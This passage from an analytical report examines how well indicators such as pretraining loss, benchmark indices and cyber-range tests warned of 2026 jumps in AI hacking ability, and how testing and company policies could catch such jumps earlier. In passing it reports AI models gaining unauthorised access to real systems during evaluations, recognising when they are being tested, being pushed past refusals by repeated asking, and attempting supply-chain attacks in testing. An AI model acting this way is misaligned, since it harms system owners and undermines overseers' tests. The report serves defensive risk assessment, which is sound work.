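| Time from disclosure to exploitation | Weakly | None | Security companies | It was falling before AI could help much |
| Reported criminal or state use | Weakly | None | Victims, investigators, AI companies | Attackers hide it and vendors advertise it |

### Pretraining loss

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is its average error on text it has not seen:

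*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

Companies used to keep their loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a shared measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. On 24 November, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluator METR that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

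The exact ratio is uncertain. Other ways of fitting the trend give values from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, records a worry that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI's sample of unseen text is small and the company changed, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how its models split text into pieces.

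The break may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that in about March 2026 it applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the fast fall could end once OpenAI has used up that backlog.

Loss has already proved unreliable as an indicator of hacking ability, because it can miss a large advance or suggest one too early. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks. The index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the difference amounted to more than eighteen months of progress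 that loss did not reflect. By Mowshowitz's reading of the curve, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, one of the two models that stood above the hacking trend in April 2026. Treating that level of loss as the danger sign would therefore have raised the alarm 14 months too early.

According to Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, OpenAI links fluent conversation to a loss of about 0.99, step-by-step reasoning to about 0.91, and transformative skill in hacking and advanced mathematics to below 0.8. But OpenAI drew these links after the abilities had appeared. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but cannot say what they will be.

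Before April, outsiders could learn nothing from loss because nobody had published it. OpenAI's record would not have covered Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and Anthropic published its own curve only on 4 December. The OpenAI record gave the public nine days' notice before AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December, but GPT-6 Astra had already been on sale for months. OpenAI's staff presumably knew Astra's loss much earlier. Yet the company concluded only in early August, after testing the model's hacking directly, that it might have reached the "Critical" level. This suggests that staff had not learned from the loss figures how good it would be at hacking.

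Companies that agreed to limit themselves by loss would also have a reason to game it. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company close to its limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, and still produce a much stronger model.

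### General tests of ability

An official who watched only Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, would have seen little sign of the April jump even after it had happened. A straight line through the index's record scores from September 2024 to March 2026 gives an expected score of about 159 for late April. GPT-5.5 Pro, released then, scored about 162, with a 90% interval of 159 to 165. That is about two months ahead of the line and could easily be chance. Mythos Preview is not among the records.

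A single company's scores were more informative. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's best score rose at about 9 points a year between February and September 2025, and then at about 23 points a year until Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. So two months before Mythos Preview, public scores suggested that Anthropic's progress had sped up. But this comparison uses three models whose scores are each uncertain by a point or two, and the pattern is easy to pick out in hindsight. Epoch AI also recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks, so someone looking in February would have seen slightly different numbers.

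General indices had also shown a faster trend already. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Because reasoning models had been around since 2024, the finding was a reason to expect rapid progress every month rather than in April specifically.

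The index was no better a guide to the later results. In a research note of 5 December, METR reported that neither Epoch AI's index nor its own showed a break matching the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll, the researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output. Depending on progress in that skill, benchmark scores can rise when loss is flat or be held back when it is falling.

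METR's time horizons cover mostly software tasks. A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is often misread as how long a model can work unattended. The model usually works several times faster than the expert. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year.

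Before April, METR's earlier results agreed with AISI's hacking trend, which made the trend more believable but gave no sign of a departure from it. METR's new results appeared on 20 November, eleven days before AISI's announcement, and covered models that people could already use. Software horizons are therefore useful for checking how steep the trend is. They would give warning of a hacking jump only if hacking and software engineering always improved together, and in April hacking seems to have improved more.

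### Tests of hacking itself

Partial progress on a range that no model had finished gave the best public warning of what happened in April. By February 2026, the average number of steps completed on AISI's 32-step range had been rising for eighteen months, and the best single run had completed 22. AISI knew this as the results came in, and its readers knew before Mythos Preview appeared. They could reasonably have expected a model to finish the range within a year or so, but they couldn't have predicted the month because the remaining steps were harder.

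A count of completed steps still needs interpretation. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. A tester who had stopped at step 11 would have judged the two models equal. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not keep a long operation on course.

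The equivalent evidence is missing for December. AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy but not how close it came, so readers had no partial result to suggest that the Astra models would succeed. Other hacking tests did show improvement. In September, Irregular reported that Astra solved 30% of medium challenges and 39% of hard ones on FrontierCyber, its tests against real products, up from 15% and 17% for Sol. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, also reported that Astra had found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own. Anyone following hacking tests thus had nearly three months' notice of a sharp rise in ability. But a score of 39% does not obviously imply success in every run on a hardened network, and the people who built Zero Energy evidently did not infer that from it.

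Larger token budgets reveal ability that an existing model already has. AISI and Irregular found gains from larger budgets in models released in November 2025. Testers could not have used those gains to predict Mythos Preview's lead on AISI's fixed-budget trend line, but they should have doubted any reassuring result from a small budget because of them.

### Use inside the company

If AI speeds up AI research, a company's own use of its models might change before its products do. The evidence so far is mostly self-reports from staff. METR (2026) cites two estimates of the increase in productivity: about fourfold, from the document Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, and about twofold, from METR's own survey. Both sources include strong warnings about relying on these figures. The first figure was published with the model in April, so it gave outsiders no advance notice of the release.

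Later figures were easier to count but not much easier to interpret. METR's *Notes* discusses Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July that under standard economic assumptions this implies each researcher achieves more than twice as much. The assumptions matter because lines of code are easy to produce and most of them may not advance the research.

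In October Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The forum writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead have got the same benefit from reasoning models that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced those models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. The difference matters for warning because a late one-off gain would leave progress fast but steady, whereas AI that improves AI research could keep accelerating it.

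Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers get a conclusion from people who saw the evidence, which is more credible than the company's word, but they get nothing they can track from month to month.

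### After the first model

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones helps predict when people outside any company's control will have an ability, but not when the ability will first appear. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, based on two results for GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. The model matched closed models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks, and a closed model almost seven months older on the ranges. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few.

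Epoch AI's general index gives similar figures. Closed models had first passed GLM-5.2's score just under seven months earlier. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed in July with a score that closed models had first passed between four and five months earlier.

Counting four to seven months from Mythos Preview's announcement gives August to early November 2026, and from Astra's release in September, January to April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps, so these dates are for planning and are not a forecast. The first people to benefit from such models may also need little money. A full run on AISI's corporate range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past this by asking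 again.

Testers can sometimes get notice of a particular open model before its weights are released. NIST published a preliminary British and American assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to release the weights. A week is enough time to alert network defenders, but they can't do much in that time.

Counts of disclosed flaws rose in April and May 2026 only after organisations had begun to use Mythos Preview, so they provided no early warning of it. The time attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed flaw is also a poor indicator. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. AI models could not yet have contributed much to that fall, so a further fall in 2026 would not by itself point to AI. The average also has almost no room left to fall.

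Reports of criminal or state use came before both jumps. The Chinese espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was the clearest sign before April, and the NCSC had been seeing more AI-driven attacks since September 2026. Such reports show that attackers want the ability and can use it, something no laboratory test can show. But these attacks would have increased even if AI hacking ability had improved steadily, and by the time anybody reports them, some victims have already been attacked.

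Based on this record, defenders outside the AI companies should watch hacking tests that current models partly fail, especially long ones, and use the open-weight lag to estimate how long they have left. Loss and internal use could give the earliest notice, but only to the companies or to governments that see their data. Loss, general indices and time horizons all measure the same few models, so improvement in all three should not count as three separate warnings.

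### From a test score to expected harm

Even with a good indicator, a defender has to guess how much damage a higher score implies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate that damage in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray works at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risk. AI companies usually add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold on some test. The team objected that nobody then knows how much risk there was or how much of it the safeguards removed.

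Their model expresses risk as expected damage per year:

risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the damage rises to about $51 million, because the increases multiply. (These figures are invented.)

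Murray and colleagues built nine such models for different kinds of attack. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated the factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a second hacking benchmark. For one kind of attack, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale, and a human expert checked those estimates for implausible values.

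The team combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which the probabilities for each one depend on those that feed into it. They then drew random values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a spread of possible damage for each kind of attack. The AI of 2025 raised the expected damage for seven of the nine kinds, and AI that could do everything in the benchmarks raised it a good deal further. All four factors contributed to the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

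The method's assumptions would be less reliable during a sudden jump. It assumes that a benchmark score measures what attackers can really do, and it fixes the relation between score and harm in advance, although defenders may adapt. Its estimates also stop rising once a model has solved both benchmarks. Cybench scores had already reached 82% by the end of 2025, so the benchmark probably could not measure most of the progress made in 2026. Experts' estimates diverged most for the hardest tasks, where a new model would matter most. Experts also agreed less about the number of attackers and attempts than about the chance of success, and testing a model cannot determine how many attackers or attempts there will be.

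The approach is still useful for warning because it shows which estimate people disagree about. Two officials who differ about whether a jump is dangerous may find that they agree on what the model can do but disagree on how many criminals will use it.

### What a crowd of forecasters expected

Another way to connect ability with harm is to ask people to forecast the harm directly. In December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. The threshold was fairly low, since a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough, and AI-written phishing emails counted as AI-enabled. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. The crowd's final probability was 4%, and the event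 did not happen.

The crowd was right, but this is weak evidence of foresight because the 4% was its last estimate before the question closed, when little time remained for an attack. A "No" also meant only that nobody had credibly reported and attributed an attack by the deadline, and governments can take months to name a culprit.

The question's exclusions matter more for warning, because a forecast can be accurate about the event it defines while the danger grows through other events. The question excluded pure espionage, so another operation like the one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 would not have counted. It also excluded criminals without state ties, so the lone attacker who reportedly used AI against Mexican government bodies did not count either. Both cases were among the best public signs of growing ability.

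The result shows that a jump in ability can occur without a publicly confirmed disaster within weeks. The period included nearly three months after Mythos Preview appeared, during which Anthropic was restricting access to it. RAND has since closed the forecasting project, so nobody will ask the same forecasters about the Astra models.

### What AI forecasters can add

AI systems can now make such forecasts. Their clearest advantage is scale, since a model can estimate hundreds of quantities and update them whenever new test results appear. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. A warning team could use similar forecasters to monitor a long list of indicators and flag those whose estimates have changed suddenly.

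The simulated experts matched the human experts less closely on the questions that matter most to a warning team. They predicted that AI would have much less effect on the number of attackers and the amount of damage than the humans did, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. They were also more certain, especially about the most capable AI. Nobody knows whether the humans or the models were right, and the models date from 2025. But a warning system that predicts less danger, with more confidence, as the threat becomes less familiar would repeat the fault Schelling found in the planners of 1941, who treated the unfamiliar as improbable.

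Better AI forecasters would still have other limits. Copies of one model share its mistakes, so agreement among them adds little evidence. The forecasters also lack access to companies' unpublished results, and someone still has to think of the right question to ask them.

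## How should models be tested so that a jump is caught early?

Tests that models partly failed gave outsiders their best warning of the April results. Testing plays the role that collection plays in intelligence work, and like a reconnaissance flight, it finds only what is there at the time. How soon testers see a jump depends on how often they test, how hard the tasks are, how much effort they put into helping the model succeed, and how closely the simulated network resembles a real one.

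### How often to test

A single test shortly before release is the easiest to arrange, but it comes too late for some dangers. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been released. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that regulators concentrate on the terms of model releases and pay too little attention to how people deploy and contain models. A release test also goes out of date if the company keeps training the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or connects it to better tools.

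Testing a model during training gives its developer more time to respond to a jump. OpenAI noticed Astra's advance in early August, while the model was still in development, and announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model had reached the "Critical" level. In the 25 days between, the company collected more evidence, strengthened its safeguards and delayed parts of the model's development and release. Even with complete access to the model, OpenAI needed more than three weeks to confirm its suspicion.

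If time horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*) during a gap of *g* months between tests, and that growth goes unseen until the next test. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking. At that rate, time horizons would grow about 2.4 times in a six-month gap. At 3.6 months, METR's latest figure for mostly software tasks, they would grow about 3.2 times. With monthly tests, they would grow about 1.2 times between tests at either rate.

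Anthropic's experience shows why companies don't simply test more often. Its safety policy originally required thorough tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) records that one round finished three days late, which let staff get better performance out of the model. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, or less if training grew fast enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. The change was reasonable at the time, because if horizons double every eight months, as AISI still estimated a year later, they grow by a factor of only 1.7 between tests six months apart.

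A possible compromise is to run a short automatic test on every checkpoint and save the thorough test for those that do unexpectedly well on it. A high score on the short test should not set off a public alarm by itself, because frequent testing produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of giving a falsely high result, the chance of at least one such result in a year is 10% with two tests and 46% with twelve.

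### How much margin an alarm needs

An alarm that goes off when a model is already dangerous is too late, so the alarm level must be lower than the danger level. Suppose a model scores just below the alarm level in one test. Nobody will notice that it has passed that level until the next test, *g* months later, and defenders then need *r* months to respond. If they also want to be safe against a jump of *j* months ahead of the trend, the alarm level *A* for a danger level *D* is

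*A* = *D* / 2^((*g* + *r* + *j*)/*d*).

The table applies this to a danger level of 20 expert hours, the length of AISI's corporate range. The seven-month jump is Epoch AI's central estimate for Mythos Preview, and the three-month response time is an assumption.

| Gap between tests | Time to respond | Allowance for a jump | Alarm level, horizons doubling every 4.7 months | Alarm level, doubling every 3.6 months |
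|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | None | 8.3 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 6 months | 3 months | None | 5.3 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 6 months | 3 months | 7 months | 1.9 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 1 month | 3 months | 7 months | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours |

A cautious tester who runs tests every six months would raise the alarm at about a tenth of the dangerous level, or a twentieth at the faster rate. If no jump came, that alarm could be sixteen months early, so it should trigger only inexpensive steps, such as a fuller test or an advisory. With monthly tests, the alarm level can be set roughly twice as high, so premature alarms would be less common.

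The danger level and the horizon in the formula must come from the same kind of test, run with the same token budget. The formula also requires a good estimate of *j*, which nobody has. If *j* is 13 months, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview, the alarm level in the third row falls from 1.9 hours to 47 minutes.

Anthropic tried to set such a margin in its first policy, which called for a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and a dangerous threshold. The buffer was measured in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). The company dropped the requirement in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict the right size for the buffer. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. After the jumps of 2026,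 they seem necessary, at least for hacking.

### Building harder tests in advance

Zero Energy took about five months to build, and the two Astra models beat it in the first round of testing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). In five months, horizons grow by a factor of 2.1 if they double every 4.7 months, or 2.6 if they double every 3.6 months. So a range that is just too hard for the best model when its builders start will probably be too easy by the time they finish.

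If the builders want the range to remain unsolved for another year, they have to plan for 17 months of progress, during which the length of tasks models can manage would grow 12 to 26 times. Suppose today's best model can manage tasks that take an expert 20 hours. The new range would then need to take an expert at least 240 hours, or six working weeks. Timing several experts on such a task would be slow and expensive, so testers will probably have to add difficulty in other ways, as AISI did by giving Zero Energy stronger security and no planted route.

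If testers wait until a model finishes the current range before they start building the next one, they will go through a period without a useful test. AISI says it has built a series of harder ranges since April, and that Zero Energy is the hardest so far. Two models now solve it every time, so the success rate can't rise further. Testers can still measure how quickly and cheaply a model gets through, and both improved a great deal between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

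A set of tasks at several difficulty levels stays useful for longer than a single pass-or-fail cyber range. Irregular's FrontierCyber can still measure a large advance because GPT-6 Astra did not solve its "Elite" level. Testers can also update an old benchmark, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench with 20 recent flaws. That was probably much quicker than building a range, but with 20 flaws, one more success changes the score by five percentage points.

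### How hard to try

A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than a success, because it may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Small token budgets are the best-documented way to underestimate a model, but poor supporting software can do so too, as Booz Allen's results showed. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, and began to track such gaps.

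The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). After 30 straight failures, it could still be as high as about 10%. At either rate, a criminal who made a hundred attempts would very likely succeed at least once.

A sensible standard, which Anthropic adopted in 2024, is for testers to match the effort they expect from attackers. For a model that only a few vetted customers can use, that might mean testing by a skilled person with ordinary tools. For an open-weight model, testers should also try retraining the model and writing special software for it, as attackers could, though they will struggle to match everything that thousands of users could try.

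Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Tests with safeguards on measure what an ordinary customer could do today, while tests with them off measure what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its restrictions. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attacker made ten such requests to Astra and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because similar requests tend to fail together and OpenAI has other safeguards besides refusals. A test meant to give early notice should have the safeguards off, because safeguards can hide growth in ability and then fail suddenly.

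Even a thorough test can mislead, because models increasingly recognise when they are in one, according to Bengio and colleagues.

### Defended networks

A range without defenders gives earlier warning than a realistic one, because models will normally learn to take over an undefended network first. However, results from a range without defenders are harder to interpret, as Zero Energy's were.

Defenders could stop many long attacks even if they rarely detect any single step. If each step of a 32-step attack has a 2% chance of alerting a security team that then stops it, the attacker gets through unnoticed 52% of the time. At 5% per step, that falls to 19%, and at 10%, to 3%. These detection rates are invented, and testers would have to measure the real ones.

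Noticing an attack is useful only if someone responds in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took a little over five hours, so a team that sees an alert on Friday evening and investigates on Monday would be far too late. A good test would record whether an alert went off and when the first one did.

Testers might learn the most by running the same cyber range twice, with and without defenders. The undefended runs would track growing ability, and the difference between the two would show how much protection the defenders provide. Human defenders vary from day to day, though, so testers would need many runs to measure that difference reliably. AI defenders would be more consistent, but they might share blind spots with the attacking model.

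### What the companies have promised

Companies run most of the early tests, and their written safety policies determine what they look for and what happens when they find it. These policies differ widely from one another in how they treat hacking.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one for the automation of research. None is for hacking, although an Anthropic model was furthest above the hacking trend in April.

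Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards that block most cyber work on its generally available models, and three levels of fuller access for vetted security professionals. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell in advance what test result would make the company tighten those restrictions.

The policy's threshold for automated research is close to what a warning system for hacking would need. One way to reach it is for overall AI progress to become twice as fast as both the rate the company expected and the best sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, with automation plausibly explaining much of the increase. Anthropic could write a similar rule for hacking scores. Its *Risk Report* (2026) already lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale.

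The consequences of crossing a threshold have become less automatic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 version separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

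Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. Just before a new report comes out, the public may be relying on information that is seven months old. Hacking horizons that double every 4.7 months would be 2.8 times as long by then. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but its policy does not list hacking among the relevant risks.

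OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for hacking ability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out a complete new attack. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and senior management decides.

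The "High" level in effect worked as an early alert. OpenAI deployed its first model at that level in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical". At a doubling time of 4.7 months, six months gives a margin of about 2.4 times between the two levels. This is far smaller than the table's margin for a company that tests every six months and wants to allow for a jump.

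*Path to Astra* describes what OpenAI did after a model crossed the threshold. The company at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also held back some larger training runs for future versions until it had set stricter security requirements, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. The Hugging Face intrusion had already prompted a two-week pause, so it isn't clear how much of this OpenAI would have done because of the threshold alone.

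Both levels depend on judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, called the "High" level vague and the "Critical" level extremely high. It warned that before AI "automated" anything, it might greatly help human hackers. But it considered misuse of hacking ability less alarming in models that stay on a company's servers, because small cases would probably be discovered before large ones and the company could then withdraw the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because models were reaching levels it had only imagined.

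The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the formula above. It sets "critical capability levels", including one for serious help with high-impact cyberattacks. It also sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level.

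| Policy | Threshold for hacking | Earlier alert | Timing | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | None | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months | Nothing specific to hacking |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" | "High", in effect | For Astra, during development and before release | Safeguards before deployment; at "Critical", during development too |
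| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A critical capability level | An alert threshold | In the 2024 version, an aim to test every three months of fine-tuning or sixfold growth in effective compute | A response plan |

None of these policies defines its hacking threshold as a score on a named test. The thresholds therefore don't become obsolete when a benchmark does, and companies can't train a model to stay just below them. But people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one, as AISI and Irregular's different impressions of Astra's skill against hardened targets suggest. A company could keep the broad definition, add a numerical alert level below it, and revise that level every few months.

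### How two governments tested Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes published their joint assessment a week later. The assessment is a good example of what government testers can do quickly and what they have to leave out.

The testers used ExploitBench and AISI's 32-step corporate network. NIST reports these results:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
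|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws (of 41) for which the model ran its own commands | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the corporate range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the range | Not given | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best closed models, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. It averaged 17 steps, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. It also finished the whole attack once. The first model to do that was Mythos Preview, released just over three months earlier. Both lags are inferred from release dates. One success in ten attempts is also a poor estimate of the true success rate, which could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

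The institutes also combined results from many tasks into one scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time after gaining 400 points. Such a scale lets testers compare models that have taken different tests. But Kimi K3's position was much less certain than the others because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

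Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and AISI planned fuller tests once the weights were public. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards and found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore measured ability. It understates how useful Kimi K3 would be to a criminal compared with the American models, which ordinary customers get with safeguards on. The limit of 100 million tokens may also have held back a model that uses more text for each step.

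Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the ability to take over a weakly defended company network is no longer limited to a few closed models. This was the most useful finding for defenders, and a quick, incomplete test was enough to establish it without ranking the models precisely.

### Recording forecasts before each test

Nobody can say how surprising the Zero Energy results were, because the range's builders had not published a prediction of when it would be defeated or how likely that was. Testers could avoid this by recording their predictions before each test. The case for doing so is an inference from the earlier failures, because there is no published trial of it on hacking tests.

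Each forecaster would give a probability for every possible result, such as the number of successes in ten attempts. If *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual result, a standard measure of surprise is

*S* = −log₂ *p*.

A result the forecaster gave a 50% chance scores 1, and one given a 5% chance scores 4.3. A single high score proves little, because unlikely things happen. Suppose forecasters give ranges that results should exceed only 5% of the time. If the forecasts were sound and their errors independent, two results in a row above the range would have a probability of 1 in 400. Errors may well be correlated when two models come out within weeks of each other, as in April, in which case the real probability would be higher.

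This method can detect a surprise on a new test that has no trend line. If several groups make forecasts, it can also help locate the failure. If AISI's staff are surprised and the developer's are not, the developer knew something it had not passed on. If both are surprised, the ability was hard to foresee even with full access. If neither is surprised but hospitals and banks are, they either did not receive the warning or did not believe it.

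Anthropic's October 2024 policy asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance on its test tasks. Written numbers would be more useful. For example, the company's threshold for automated research compares progress with the rate Anthropic would "expect", and outsiders can't check that comparison unless Anthropic records its expectation beforehand.

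Forecasts could also mislead. A faulty test can produce a surprising score, as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy might have done. Forecasters who fear embarrassment may give ranges so wide that no result could fall outside them, although the formula penalises this over time because such forecasts assign little probability to the actual result. A model can also be dangerous even if forecasters correctly predicted its abilities. Even so, a forecast takes about an hour to write, and after a dozen tests a government would know whether its experts habitually underestimate progress in hacking, as the respondents to AI Digest's survey did.

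### Cost, secrecy and help for attackers

Running the tests is fairly cheap. Ten runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $1,700 at the median price, so monthly tests would cost about $20,000 a year in computing. Expert labour costs more, including the months spent building each range and the days spent reading what the models did. A government with a limited budget should probably spend more on new tests than on extra runs of old ones.

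Secrecy is harder to deal with, because companies don't want rivals to learn about unreleased models, and testers who publish everything may lose access. Testers can instead seal their forecasts and results for a while by publishing a hash of each document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and releasing the document months later. Readers can then confirm that the forecast came before the test. This keeps the records honest, but a sealed result doesn't warn anyone until it is released.

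Tests may also help attackers. They can train a hacking model on a public set of hacking tasks, and criminals can use published scores to choose which free model to download. NIST's report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks was useful to both defenders and attackers, though a criminal could have found this out by trying the model. Keeping tasks private reduces the risk that attackers will train on them and also prevents models from learning the answers, but outsiders then can't check the test for faults. Publishing the average step a model reached, without the route it took, would give defenders most of what they need while helping attackers very little.

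Testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges three incidents in which Claude models running without cyber safeguards gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Stricter isolation makes such incidents less likely, but it takes time and money, and it has to be done correctly more often as testing becomes more frequent.

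## Why do leaders fail to act on good warnings?

The people who test AI models rarely control the budgets, networks and laws that would have to change if they found a jump in hacking ability, so they have to persuade the people who do. In several well-documented warning failures, analysts passed on good evidence and leaders still did not act on it.

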